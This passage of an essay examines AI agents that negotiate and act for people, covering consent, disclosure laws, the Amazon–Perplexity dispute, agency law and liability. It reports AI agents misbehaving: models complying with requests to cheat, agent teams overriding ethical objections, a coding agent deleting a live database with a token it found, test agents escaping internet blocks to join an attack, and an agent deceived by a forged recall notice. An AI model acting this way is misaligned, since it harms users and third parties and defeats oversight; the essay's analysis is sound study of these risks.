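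Another reply is that people who speak for others also misjudge them. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Albrecht adds that aid agencies often use untrained interpreters, and that refugees may tell outsiders what they think will bring help. Simulations built from old surveys probably inherit some of these errors.

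Elected politicians have the right to decide because voters chose them and can remove them. The right can't depend on accuracy, since many politicians misjudge what their constituents want. A more accurate simulation therefore doesn't acquire the right, but it may help a politician use it well. If she wrongly believes that her constituents oppose a cycle lane, for example, a good simulation could give her reason to check.

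The most persuasive reply is that a simulation can improve a plan before anyone asks the public about it. Wang and colleagues accept this use for pilot studies, and Albrecht suggests trying out survey questions on an avatar first. The council could learn that its leaflet is confusing or that it forgot about deliveries, and then hold a better consultation.

The council would still have to be careful about which plans it lets the simulation rule out. Suppose it tests ten plans on simulated residents and puts the two most popular to a real vote. If the simulated drivers all oppose any closure, a Sunday-only closure may never reach the ballot, even if some real drivers would accept it. The council could reduce this risk by letting real residents add plans.

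## Consent of the represented, the other side and the person simulated

Using an AI agent as a stand-in can require consent from several people. When Ana sends an agent to sell her bicycle to Ben, she has to consent to what it does in her name, and Ben may want a say in whether he deals with a machine. If Ana first rehearses the sale on a model of Ben, she is simulating him without having asked him. The conditions for consent differ because the person represented, the other side and the person simulated each have something different at stake.

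### How often a principal should have to approve

Ana's consent counts if she understands what kinds of deal the agent can make and how much she could lose. Nobody may hide a fact that would change her mind, such as a commission paid to the agent's supplier, and she must be able to withdraw her consent for deals the agent hasn't made yet. She can consent once to everything, separately to each deal, or only to deals above a threshold.

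Suppose a household's agents conduct 40 negotiations a week. Thirty are for purchases of about $5, eight for about $25 and two for about $150, for a total of about $650. An agent might ask for approval before opening a negotiation, before making its best offer and before closing the deal. The table assumes that reading a request properly takes two minutes.

| Arrangement | Requests a week | Reading time | Spending without prior approval |
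|---|---|---|---|
| One broad authorisation | 0 | 0 | $650 |
| Three approvals in every negotiation | 120 | 4 hours | $0 |
| One approval for deals of $20 or more | 10 | 20 minutes | $150 |
| One approval for deals of $100 or more | 2 | 4 minutes | $350 |

Hardly anyone would properly review every request, though requiring approval for each one looks safest. If one request in 100 contains something the user would refuse, reading all 120 requests a week takes four hours and catches about 1.2 of them, or one every 200 minutes. The average deal is worth about $16, so she has no good reason to keep reading. She will start clicking "yes" without looking, and the log will show 120 acts of consent a week to requests she never considered.

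Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch showed in a 2018 paper that people can give such agreement without knowing what they are agreeing to. They asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause in its terms that required their first-born child as payment.

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have replaced approval with supervision. Supervision works less well in bargaining, where a deal may bind the user before she sees it. A right to cancel would help. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases from businesses, but it wouldn't cover a private sale like Ana's.

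A threshold is probably the best compromise for most people. In the example, ten requests a week cover 77% of the money, and a user might read all ten. The threshold also needs a weekly cap, because an agent with a $100 limit could split a $150 purchase into two of $75. It should also depend on the deal's other terms, since accepting a free trial can give away the user's contacts or waive her right to sue. Because agents sometimes mislead their own users, a request should show the other side's actual terms alongside the agent's summary.

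Broad authorisation is reasonable when the worst outcome is small and known in advance. Participants in Project Deal did not approve anything after their interviews, but they could spend only $100, and it was their employer's money.

### Whether the other side can refuse a machine

Private buyers and sellers can generally choose whom they deal with, so Ben may insist on talking to Ana herself, and he doesn't need a good reason. But if Ana uses an agent because a disability makes messages or phone calls hard for her, refusing the agent may amount to refusing to deal with her. A water company should also have less freedom to refuse the agent than Ben does, because Ana can't switch to another one.

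People can only refuse to deal with a machine if they know they are dealing with one. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues had chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When customers didn't know that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled workers did. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. The information clearly mattered to customers, though some may have turned down a good offer out of prejudice. A company that would lose that many sales by disclosing its chatbot is unlikely to do so voluntarily.

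Several laws now require disclosure of AI use. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one, unless this is obvious. California bans passing off a bot as a person in order to sell people something or influence their vote. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using AI if a consumer clearly asks.

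These laws protect humans who talk to machines. If Ben sends an agent too, they don't clearly require Ana's agent to identify itself to his. They also don't require an agent to reveal whom it works for. American agency law lets an agent bargain for a principal it never mentions, although Ben could cancel the deal if Ana's agent denied having a principal and knew that he wouldn't have dealt with Ana. Ben should know that he is dealing with an AI, and that a real person has authorised it and will honour the deal. He should also be free to say no.

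### Amazon and the shopping agents

The best-known dispute over refusing to deal with AI agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop through a user's own Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued a few days later, alleging computer fraud because Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and a danger to user choice (Insurance Journal, 2025).

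A district court barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal hacking statute. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers themselves. The court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person". This is close to Hobbes's view that an authorised act belongs to its author, though the court limited its holding to access under that statute and decided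 only that Amazon was unlikely to win.

The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the ruling allows Amazon to regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse on the evening of September 20 and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. It also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Like the students shown the clause about their first-born child, few of these customers will have read the conditions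 carefully. Since the court treats the user as the one accessing the site, the legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether users themselves could now face claims.

An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Even *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), which argues that users are entitled to send an agent, supports openness. It says agents should identify their purpose and principal, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. But Amazon's two demands conflict. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so developers have a reason to hide their agents as long as Amazon blocks them all.

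A refusal deserves more respect when it has a specific reason. Amazon says Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. If Amazon is right, blocking Muse would protect customers too. A blanket refusal is harder for Amazon to justify than for Ben, because Amazon is much harder for shoppers to replace and offers its own agent.

### A dead man's statement

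Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing on May 1, 2025, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*, and a video of an AI likeness of him came last. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, which identified the likeness as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" and addressed a message of forgiveness to Horcasitas.

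ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that Judge Todd Lang said "I love that AI", called the message genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, a year more than prosecutors had asked for.

Wales didn't need her brother's consent to speak for herself. If she had told the judge that she thought he would forgive Horcasitas, the judge would have heard the opinion of someone who knew him well. The video presented that opinion as Pelkey's own words, and Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, objected to ABC15 that this was "putting words in his mouth". Wales wanted the maximum sentence, which suggests that she was trying to portray her brother's views rather than her own, though it doesn't show that she got them right. The judge attributed the forgiveness to Pelkey even though the video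 disclosed that it was made with AI, so disclosure may not be enough to stop people from treating a script as testimony.

Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family argued on appeal that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos at such hearings. On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing because the video was not reliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) notes that the likeness had called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. The ruling helps Horcasitas, whose punishment was at stake, more than it helps Pelkey. A family that wants to avoid wronging either man could say in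 its own voice what it believes the victim would have said.

### Foreign leaders and patients who cannot speak

Not everyone who is simulated has strong grounds to object. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Intelligence agencies have always tried to predict what leaders will do, and leaders have no general right to be unpredictable. Ben likewise has no strong grounds to object when Ana tests prices on a model of him, since bargainers always guess at each other's limits. But if the CIA published a chatbot's answers as a president's actual position, it would be attributing statements to the president that the president never made.

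Consent seems necessary when the simulation uses private material, when an audience will take its output for the person's own words, or when its answer replaces one the person was entitled to give. Refugee avatars can be objectionable for the last two reasons. The CIA's chatbots may well draw on stolen secrets, but that raises the same arguments as any other spying.

When a patient can't make a treatment decision, doctors usually turn to a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that these surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices correctly only 68% of the time. One proposal was to predict a patient's choice from what people of similar age, sex and background prefer, but critics replied that this ignores the patient's own reasons. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues instead proposed training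 a language model on material specific to the patient, such as emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions. They argued that its predictions would better reflect the patient's values.

Most patients' writings probably don't contain enough information to predict their treatment choices, since most models predict even personality poorly from such writings. Someone's work emails may reveal little about whether she would accept a ventilator.

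Permission is easier to settle, because people can decide it while they are healthy. A woman could decide which of her writings a model may use, and whether it should advise her daughter or act as a delegate with the power to overrule her daughter.

### How far likeness and data laws reach

Laws against unauthorised digital replicas mostly protect how a person looks and sounds. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, covers a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. A text model that predicts which offers a particular person would accept needs none of these, so such laws barely affect it.

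Data protection law comes closer to covering a person's judgement. California counts inferences about a consumer's preferences and attitudes as personal information. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers opinions about an identifiable person, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A landlord who rejects a tenant mainly because a model predicts she will soon want to leave might fall under the same rule. But the GDPR doesn't cover the dead, and it exempts purely personal activities, which probably include Ana's rehearsal with a simulated Ben.

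### If a perfect model of you would accept

Suppose a model predicts Ana's decisions perfectly. While she is asleep, Ben offers the model $45 for her bicycle, and it accepts. In the morning he comes to collect the bicycle. Ana would have agreed if he had asked her, but does she owe it to him?

The best-known argument that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind a person comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Writing in 1973 about Rawls's theory of justice, he said that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than "a pale form of an actual contract". In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin accepted that a person's reasons for agreeing to something, such as its fairness, may also be reasons to hold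 him to it, but he argued that the imagined agreement adds nothing to those reasons.

The man with the painting didn't know what it was worth, whereas Ana knows everything she needs to and would accept today. She still doesn't owe Ben the bicycle, because consent is something a person does. In the same way, a bride who is certain to say "I do" isn't married until she says it. Until Ana consents, she is free to wait or to ignore Ben.

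If a model's prediction of what Ana would accept could bind her, Ben could also exploit her easily. He could try every price and every story on the model, restart it whenever it refused, and hold her to the worst terms it ever accepted. The real Ana would remember his earlier offers and could stop answering.

If Ana had instead told Ben last week that she would honour whatever her model accepted, she would owe him the bicycle, but only because of that promise. Without such a promise, even a perfect model only gives Ben a reason to ask her.

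### When people act on hypothetical consent

Doctors do rely on something like hypothetical consent. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim hasn't asked him, and people often justify the operation by saying that he would have agreed. Her case differs from Ben's in several ways:

- the patient can't answer, and waiting until he can might kill him;
- the operation is for his benefit and not for hers;
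- as far as she knows, he hasn't refused it;
- he takes over the decisions again when he wakes up.

A known refusal overrides other considerations. In 1979 an Ontario doctor gave a blood transfusion to Georgette Malette, an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing blood. The courts awarded her $20,000 in damages, even though the transfusion may well have saved her life.

Even when doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, hypothetical consent doesn't create a contract. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), two doctors operated on a man who had been in a streetcar accident and who died without regaining consciousness. The Arkansas Supreme Court let them charge his estate a reasonable fee, but treated his agreement to pay as a legal fiction and ruled that his wealth was irrelevant. If the court had enforced what he would have accepted, the doctors could have claimed far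 more, because a rich man in danger of death might have agreed to pay almost anything.

Some philosophers give hypothetical consent more weight than Dworkin did. David Enoch argued in 2017 that it can matter in itself when it reflects a person's deepest commitments, because a decision that fits those commitments respects her autonomy even if she never made it. This helps explain why a doctor should ask what a particular patient would want, and not only what most patients want. A good prediction can therefore guide a daughter who already has the authority to decide for her mother, but it doesn't give that authority to the hospital that owns the model.

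## Accountability when an agent strikes the deal

When a deal made by an AI agent goes wrong, courts and legislatures mostly place the loss first on the person or company using the agent, but they have not settled when the agent's supplier should pay instead. Moral blame is a separate question. Experiments suggest some people will have a machine do things they would not do themselves.

### Actual and apparent authority

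Suppose again that Ana sets a floor of $50 for her bicycle and her agent sells it to Ben for $45. If the agent were human, an American court would first look for actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. Ana's agent knew about the $50 floor, so it couldn't reasonably believe she wanted to sell for $45 and had no actual authority to do so.

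The court would then look for apparent authority, which exists when something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If Ana's listing invites buyers to agree a price with her agent, Ben can reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to accept $45. Ana then has to hand over the bicycle, though she could claim the missing $5 from the agent for disobeying her. If Ben knew about the floor, or if the price were $1, he could hardly have a reasonable belief that the agent had authority.

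Under Hobbes's rule, Ben bears the risk of dealing with an agent whose authority he doesn't know. The doctrine of apparent authority moves much of that risk to Ana, who chose the agent and can supervise it more easily than Ben can.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the 2006 Restatement of Agency, warns against applying these rules wholesale to AI agents, even though they seem to fit well. Mik (2026) reviews her argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. A legal agent has to be a person who can consent to the role and pay for losses it causes, but a program is not a legal person and owns nothing. DeMott therefore regards an AI agent as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, "and not the common law agent of either."

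Ana would probably still owe Ben the bicycle. If the agent is her tool, its acceptance of $45 counts as hers. But she can't recover the $5 from a tool, so any claim she has must be against the company that supplied it.

DeMott would keep apparent authority as a possible basis for liability when someone presents a program to others as able to deal for them. Mik doubts that this is necessary, since the user of a tool is liable anyway. She adds that a shopper who chats with Amazon's bot probably sees only Amazon, not an agent acting for a principal. This second objection is weaker when an agent represents an individual. If Ana's agent bargains with Ben, he knows that she and the agent are separate, and he may well wonder what she has allowed it to do.

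Agency law also treats a principal as knowing the relevant facts that her agent knows. If Ben tells Ana's agent that he needs a bicycle strong enough for a child seat, Ana would count as knowing this even if she never read the message. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify lawsuits over opaque AI systems. Mik replies that the rule was made for human memory, and that what a neural network "knows" is hard to extract. A workable compromise might be to treat Ana as knowing only what people told her agent during the negotiation, which either side could prove with a log.

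### What the statutes settle

American law dealt with contracts made by machines long before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Its official comments call such an agent a tool of the person who uses it. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Minnesota's version, published by the Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

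The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The act leaves open how to attribute an action that goes against the person's instructions. The drafters of the 1999 act expected this to become harder. In their comments, they predicted that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

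The 1999 act also protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's machine. If Ben types $500 when he means $50, and Ana's agent gives him no chance to correct it, he can cancel. He has to tell Ana promptly, return anything he received and not have benefited from it. No contract can remove this right. The right doesn't cover mistakes by Ana's own agent, so for those she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is often less generous.

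The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that an automated system's action is attributed to the person the parties have agreed on. If they have no agreement, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. To identify that person, a court can consider who controlled the system's settings and who benefited from the action. A person cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

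An optional article softens this. The other side can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. An honest Ben who pays $45 is probably safe because that is an ordinary price for the bicycle, but he would have trouble if he paid $1.

Deciding what someone "should have known" is harder when machines act on both sides. In 2017, after a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2 in 2020. It considered what B2C2's programmer knew and found he had not known that anyone would be trading by mistake. UNCITRAL considered including guidance on inferring a user's state of mind from how a system was designed and put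 into operation, but left the matter to judges. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, so a court might have to look for Ana's intentions in her brief.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on an AI system's statements concerns a chatbot that gave wrong information about a refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of CA$1,630.36, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the refund.

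In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

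The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, although *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes the ruling as holding the airline to its chatbot's promise. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. The damages equalled what Moffatt would have saved if Air Canada had kept the promise, but the legal basis still matters. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might defeat a negligence claim, whereas care is usually no defence to breaking a contract. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts don't have to follow it.

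### When the supplier may have to pay

More recent American law has focused on stopping companies from blaming the software. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from blaming harm on an AI system they built, altered or used. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026).

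The supplier of an AI agent can be liable as well as the user. A court let job applicants' discrimination claims against the software company Workday go ahead on the theory that employers had used its screening tool as their agent. Suppliers and businesses can agree on who will pay for mistakes, but PYMNTS notes that such agreements don't bind consumers or regulators. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes the question of who is liable as unsettled in the United States and suggests asking who was in the best position to prevent the harm.

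### A forged recall notice

Suppose a buyer named Carl sends Ana's agent a forged notice saying that the manufacturer has recalled her bicycle because its frame can crack. The agent sells him the bicycle for $30, although Ana's floor was $50. Ben was ready to pay $55, so she has lost $25.

Carl will have trouble enforcing the sale. The agent's acceptance counts as Ana's, but a contract obtained by fraud is voidable, which means the victim can cancel it. A court should treat Ana as the victim, even though Carl deceived a program and she never saw the notice, because the deception produced an acceptance that counts as hers. If Carl has already collected the bicycle, she can return his $30 and demand the bicycle back. But if he has sold it to someone who knew nothing of the fraud, that person can normally keep it, and Ana can only claim damages from Carl.

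Ana's position is worse if Carl is a rival seller who posted the forged notice online and Ben paid the $30 in good faith. American contract law generally doesn't let the victim of an outsider's fraud cancel a sale to an honest buyer who has already paid. Ben keeps the bicycle, and Ana has to pursue Carl. She would have a better case for cancelling if $30 was so low that Ben should have suspected a mistake.

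If Ana sues the agent's supplier, she can point out that a simple check would have blocked any sale below $50. Her best claim is for breach of contract, if the supplier promised that the agent would respect her limit, but its terms of service probably cap or exclude damages. Suing for a defective product is harder because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such cases. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after December 9, 2026, compensate for injury and for damaged property or data, but not for a bad price. California's statute would stop the supplier from blaming the agent, but it doesn't give Ana a new claim. UNCITRAL's model law leaves claims against suppliers to other law. The duties in the proposed AI AGENT Act might help her more.

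Her fraud claim against Carl is the strongest in law but the least likely to get her money back, because she has to find him and going to court could cost more than $25. Moffatt's tribunal fees alone were $125.

The supplier should probably repay Ana whenever its agent breaks a numerical limit, and then pursue Carl itself. It can add the check once for all its users, and it may see the same forged notice in hundreds of negotiations. American law similarly caps a cardholder's liability for a stolen credit card at $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software design can address some concerns of agency law, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. For example, a marketplace server could reject any sale below a registered floor. That would have stopped this sale, but it would not have helped if Carl's notice had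 persuaded the agent to accept $50 instead of $55.

### Cheating through a machine

Carl's fraud was deliberate. A more common worry is that people who would not lie in person will let an agent lie for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people privately roll a die ten times and earn one cent for each point they report. An honest player earns 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a six earns 60.

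In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or delegated the reporting to a program. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

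A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the lie to the machine, without spelling it out as they would in a rule such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6". This doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected.

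The stakes were tiny and no other participant lost money. Some people may have taken a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission to use it, though changing the labels did not change the results. Even so, the dial resembles how people are likely to instruct a bargaining agent. A seller who would never invent a rival bidder herself may tell her agent to get the best price it can, and not ask how it does so.

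### Whether the agent refuses

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About 25% asked for some cheating, and they were not significantly more likely to ask an AI agent to cheat than a human one. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Many of the 975 people who acted as human agents, by contrast, reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying.

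Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where players declared income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, while AI agents carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. About 15 in 100 principals in the die game asked for full cheating. Human agents would carry out about 4 to 6 of those requests, and AI agents about 14. AI agents could therefore increase cheating even if people didn't ask for it more often.

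Reminders to be honest reduced compliance with dishonest instructions, but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective reminder was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. Suppliers of bargaining agents would find it hard to rely on such specific bans, because they would have to anticipate every kind of lie, including invented bidders and false deadlines. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

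Experiments with human agents had already shown that delegation can make people more selfish. In 2010, John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had people repeatedly divide money with a recipient or hire agents to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals didn't have to order an agent to be selfish, since they could hire one that already was. When Köbis and colleagues had people choose agents by their record in the die game, people also preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

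In a 2012 experiment, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested who gets blamed when someone delegates a decision and the result is unfair. One player could give all four players 5 points each, or give himself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also leave the choice to the second player. When she chose the unfair split, the other two mostly punished her and largely spared the player who had delegated.

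Punishing a program instead of its user would achieve nothing. If people direct their anger at the software anyway, the user escapes blame and nobody else has a reason to behave better. The die experiments suggest that people don't need someone else to blame, since giving a vague instruction may be enough to keep them from feeling dishonest.

### Companies made of agents

Dividing work among several AI agents may add to the problem. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a study from Anthropic, compared single agents with organisations of agents on simulated consulting and software tasks. On average, the organisations scored significantly higher on business goals and lower on ethics. Human raters also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

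EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports scores for a lending task in which charging more to borrowers with poor credit could raise profits. On scales from 0 to 1, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. An organisation of agents using the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. In a task about detecting sepsis in intensive care, single agents tended to put more weight on not missing cases.

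Single agents refused tasks more often, which accounts for part of the difference, but the work they finished was also less harmful. Another possible explanation is that the organisations were more capable. The researchers chose tasks in which business goals could conflict with ethics, so a system that got better at making money would tend to score worse on ethics. But EconoTimes also reports that agents with narrow duties, such as financial projections, sometimes focused on these at the expense of the wider ethical goal, and that some went ahead despite a colleague's ethical objection. Human companies have the same problem. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gaps between organisations and single agents were smaller on the consulting tasks.

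These are simulations, and real companies might supervise their agents more closely. Still, the results weaken a company's defence that it tested each agent on its own and found it well behaved. A careful company would also have to test the agents together.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that AI systems can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. These philosophers assume that people are responsible for an outcome only if they intended it, foresaw it or controlled what produced it. With some AI agents, they argue, no person meets any of these conditions, and the agent itself can't be responsible. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for the law, since the user may not have fully chosen the harmful steps and the developer may not have specifically foreseen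 them.

Brinsa describes an incident that seems to fit. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token for the company's cloud hosting in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database. As far as the account shows, nobody intended the deletion or predicted the steps that led to it.

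But people chose the agent, let it work where it could reach that file, and left a powerful token there. Others designed and supplied the agent. All of them can be asked to justify what they did. They didn't need to foresee the exact steps, only that an agent with access to a token might misuse it. Similarly, an owner who expects his dog to bite someone is still responsible if it bites a different person.

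People can also be accountable for what agents do under vague instructions. Someone who sets an agent's goal to "maximize profit" has not told it to lie, but she has chosen an instruction that makes lying likely, and she can be held accountable for that choice. A manager who gives one agent a profit target and another the job of raising ethical concerns is accountable for what happens when the first agent ignores the second.

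The reply doesn't always identify someone who deserves blame. Ana might choose a well-tested agent and instruct it clearly, and its supplier might take every reasonable precaution, yet the agent might still cause a serious loss through a rare error. Somebody can still pay for the loss, as employers often pay for the mistakes of employees they supervised well. A victim who wants someone to admit wrongdoing may get only money, but that also happens after many accidents that don't involve AI.

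A more practical problem arises when nobody can find the person behind an agent. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that role. She argues that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix this. If an agent had legal personality but no money or known owner, its victims would still get no compensation.

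The case of OpenAI tests whether a company is accountable for supplying and instructing agents. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, its agents got around protections meant to block internet access. Outside investigators estimated that about 700 agents were later involved in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though EconoTimes notes that they called their findings preliminary. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI over the attack, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). OpenAI built the agents, set their tasks and ran the tests, so it is hard to argue that no one is accountable, even if no employee wanted the attack.

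### The records a claim would need

Moffatt won partly because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal therefore assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. Courts could make the same assumption about a missing agent log when the party that should have kept it offers no good explanation.

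Ana's dispute over the forged notice would need more than a screenshot.

| What a court would need to know | Record that could show it |
|---|---|
| What Ana allowed | Her instructions and every later change, with times |
| What the buyer could reasonably believe | The listing and the agent's messages to him |
| Whether someone deceived the agent | The other side's original messages and documents |
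| Whether the agent was faulty | The model version, the supplier's own instructions and the results of automatic checks |
| What Ana approved | Each request as she saw it, with her answer |
| Whom she can sue | The verified identity of the person behind each account |

UNCITRAL discussed rules on disclosing a system's deployer, operation logs and malfunctions, but left these requirements to other law. It also acknowledged that users may be unable to get this information when an outside supplier has a right to keep it secret.

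The supplier may hold most of the evidence against itself. It could give the marketplace a digital fingerprint of each log when the deal closes. The fingerprint would expose later changes to the log without revealing its contents, which have to stay private in the meantime because they include Ana's limit.

A company that runs many agents would also need to keep the messages they send each other. If one agent warns that a loan offer exploits poor borrowers and another sends the offer anyway, the warning will appear in those messages but not in the finished contract. A court could then ask why nobody at the company had arranged for a person to see the warning.

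## Prices and conventions that no one agreed to

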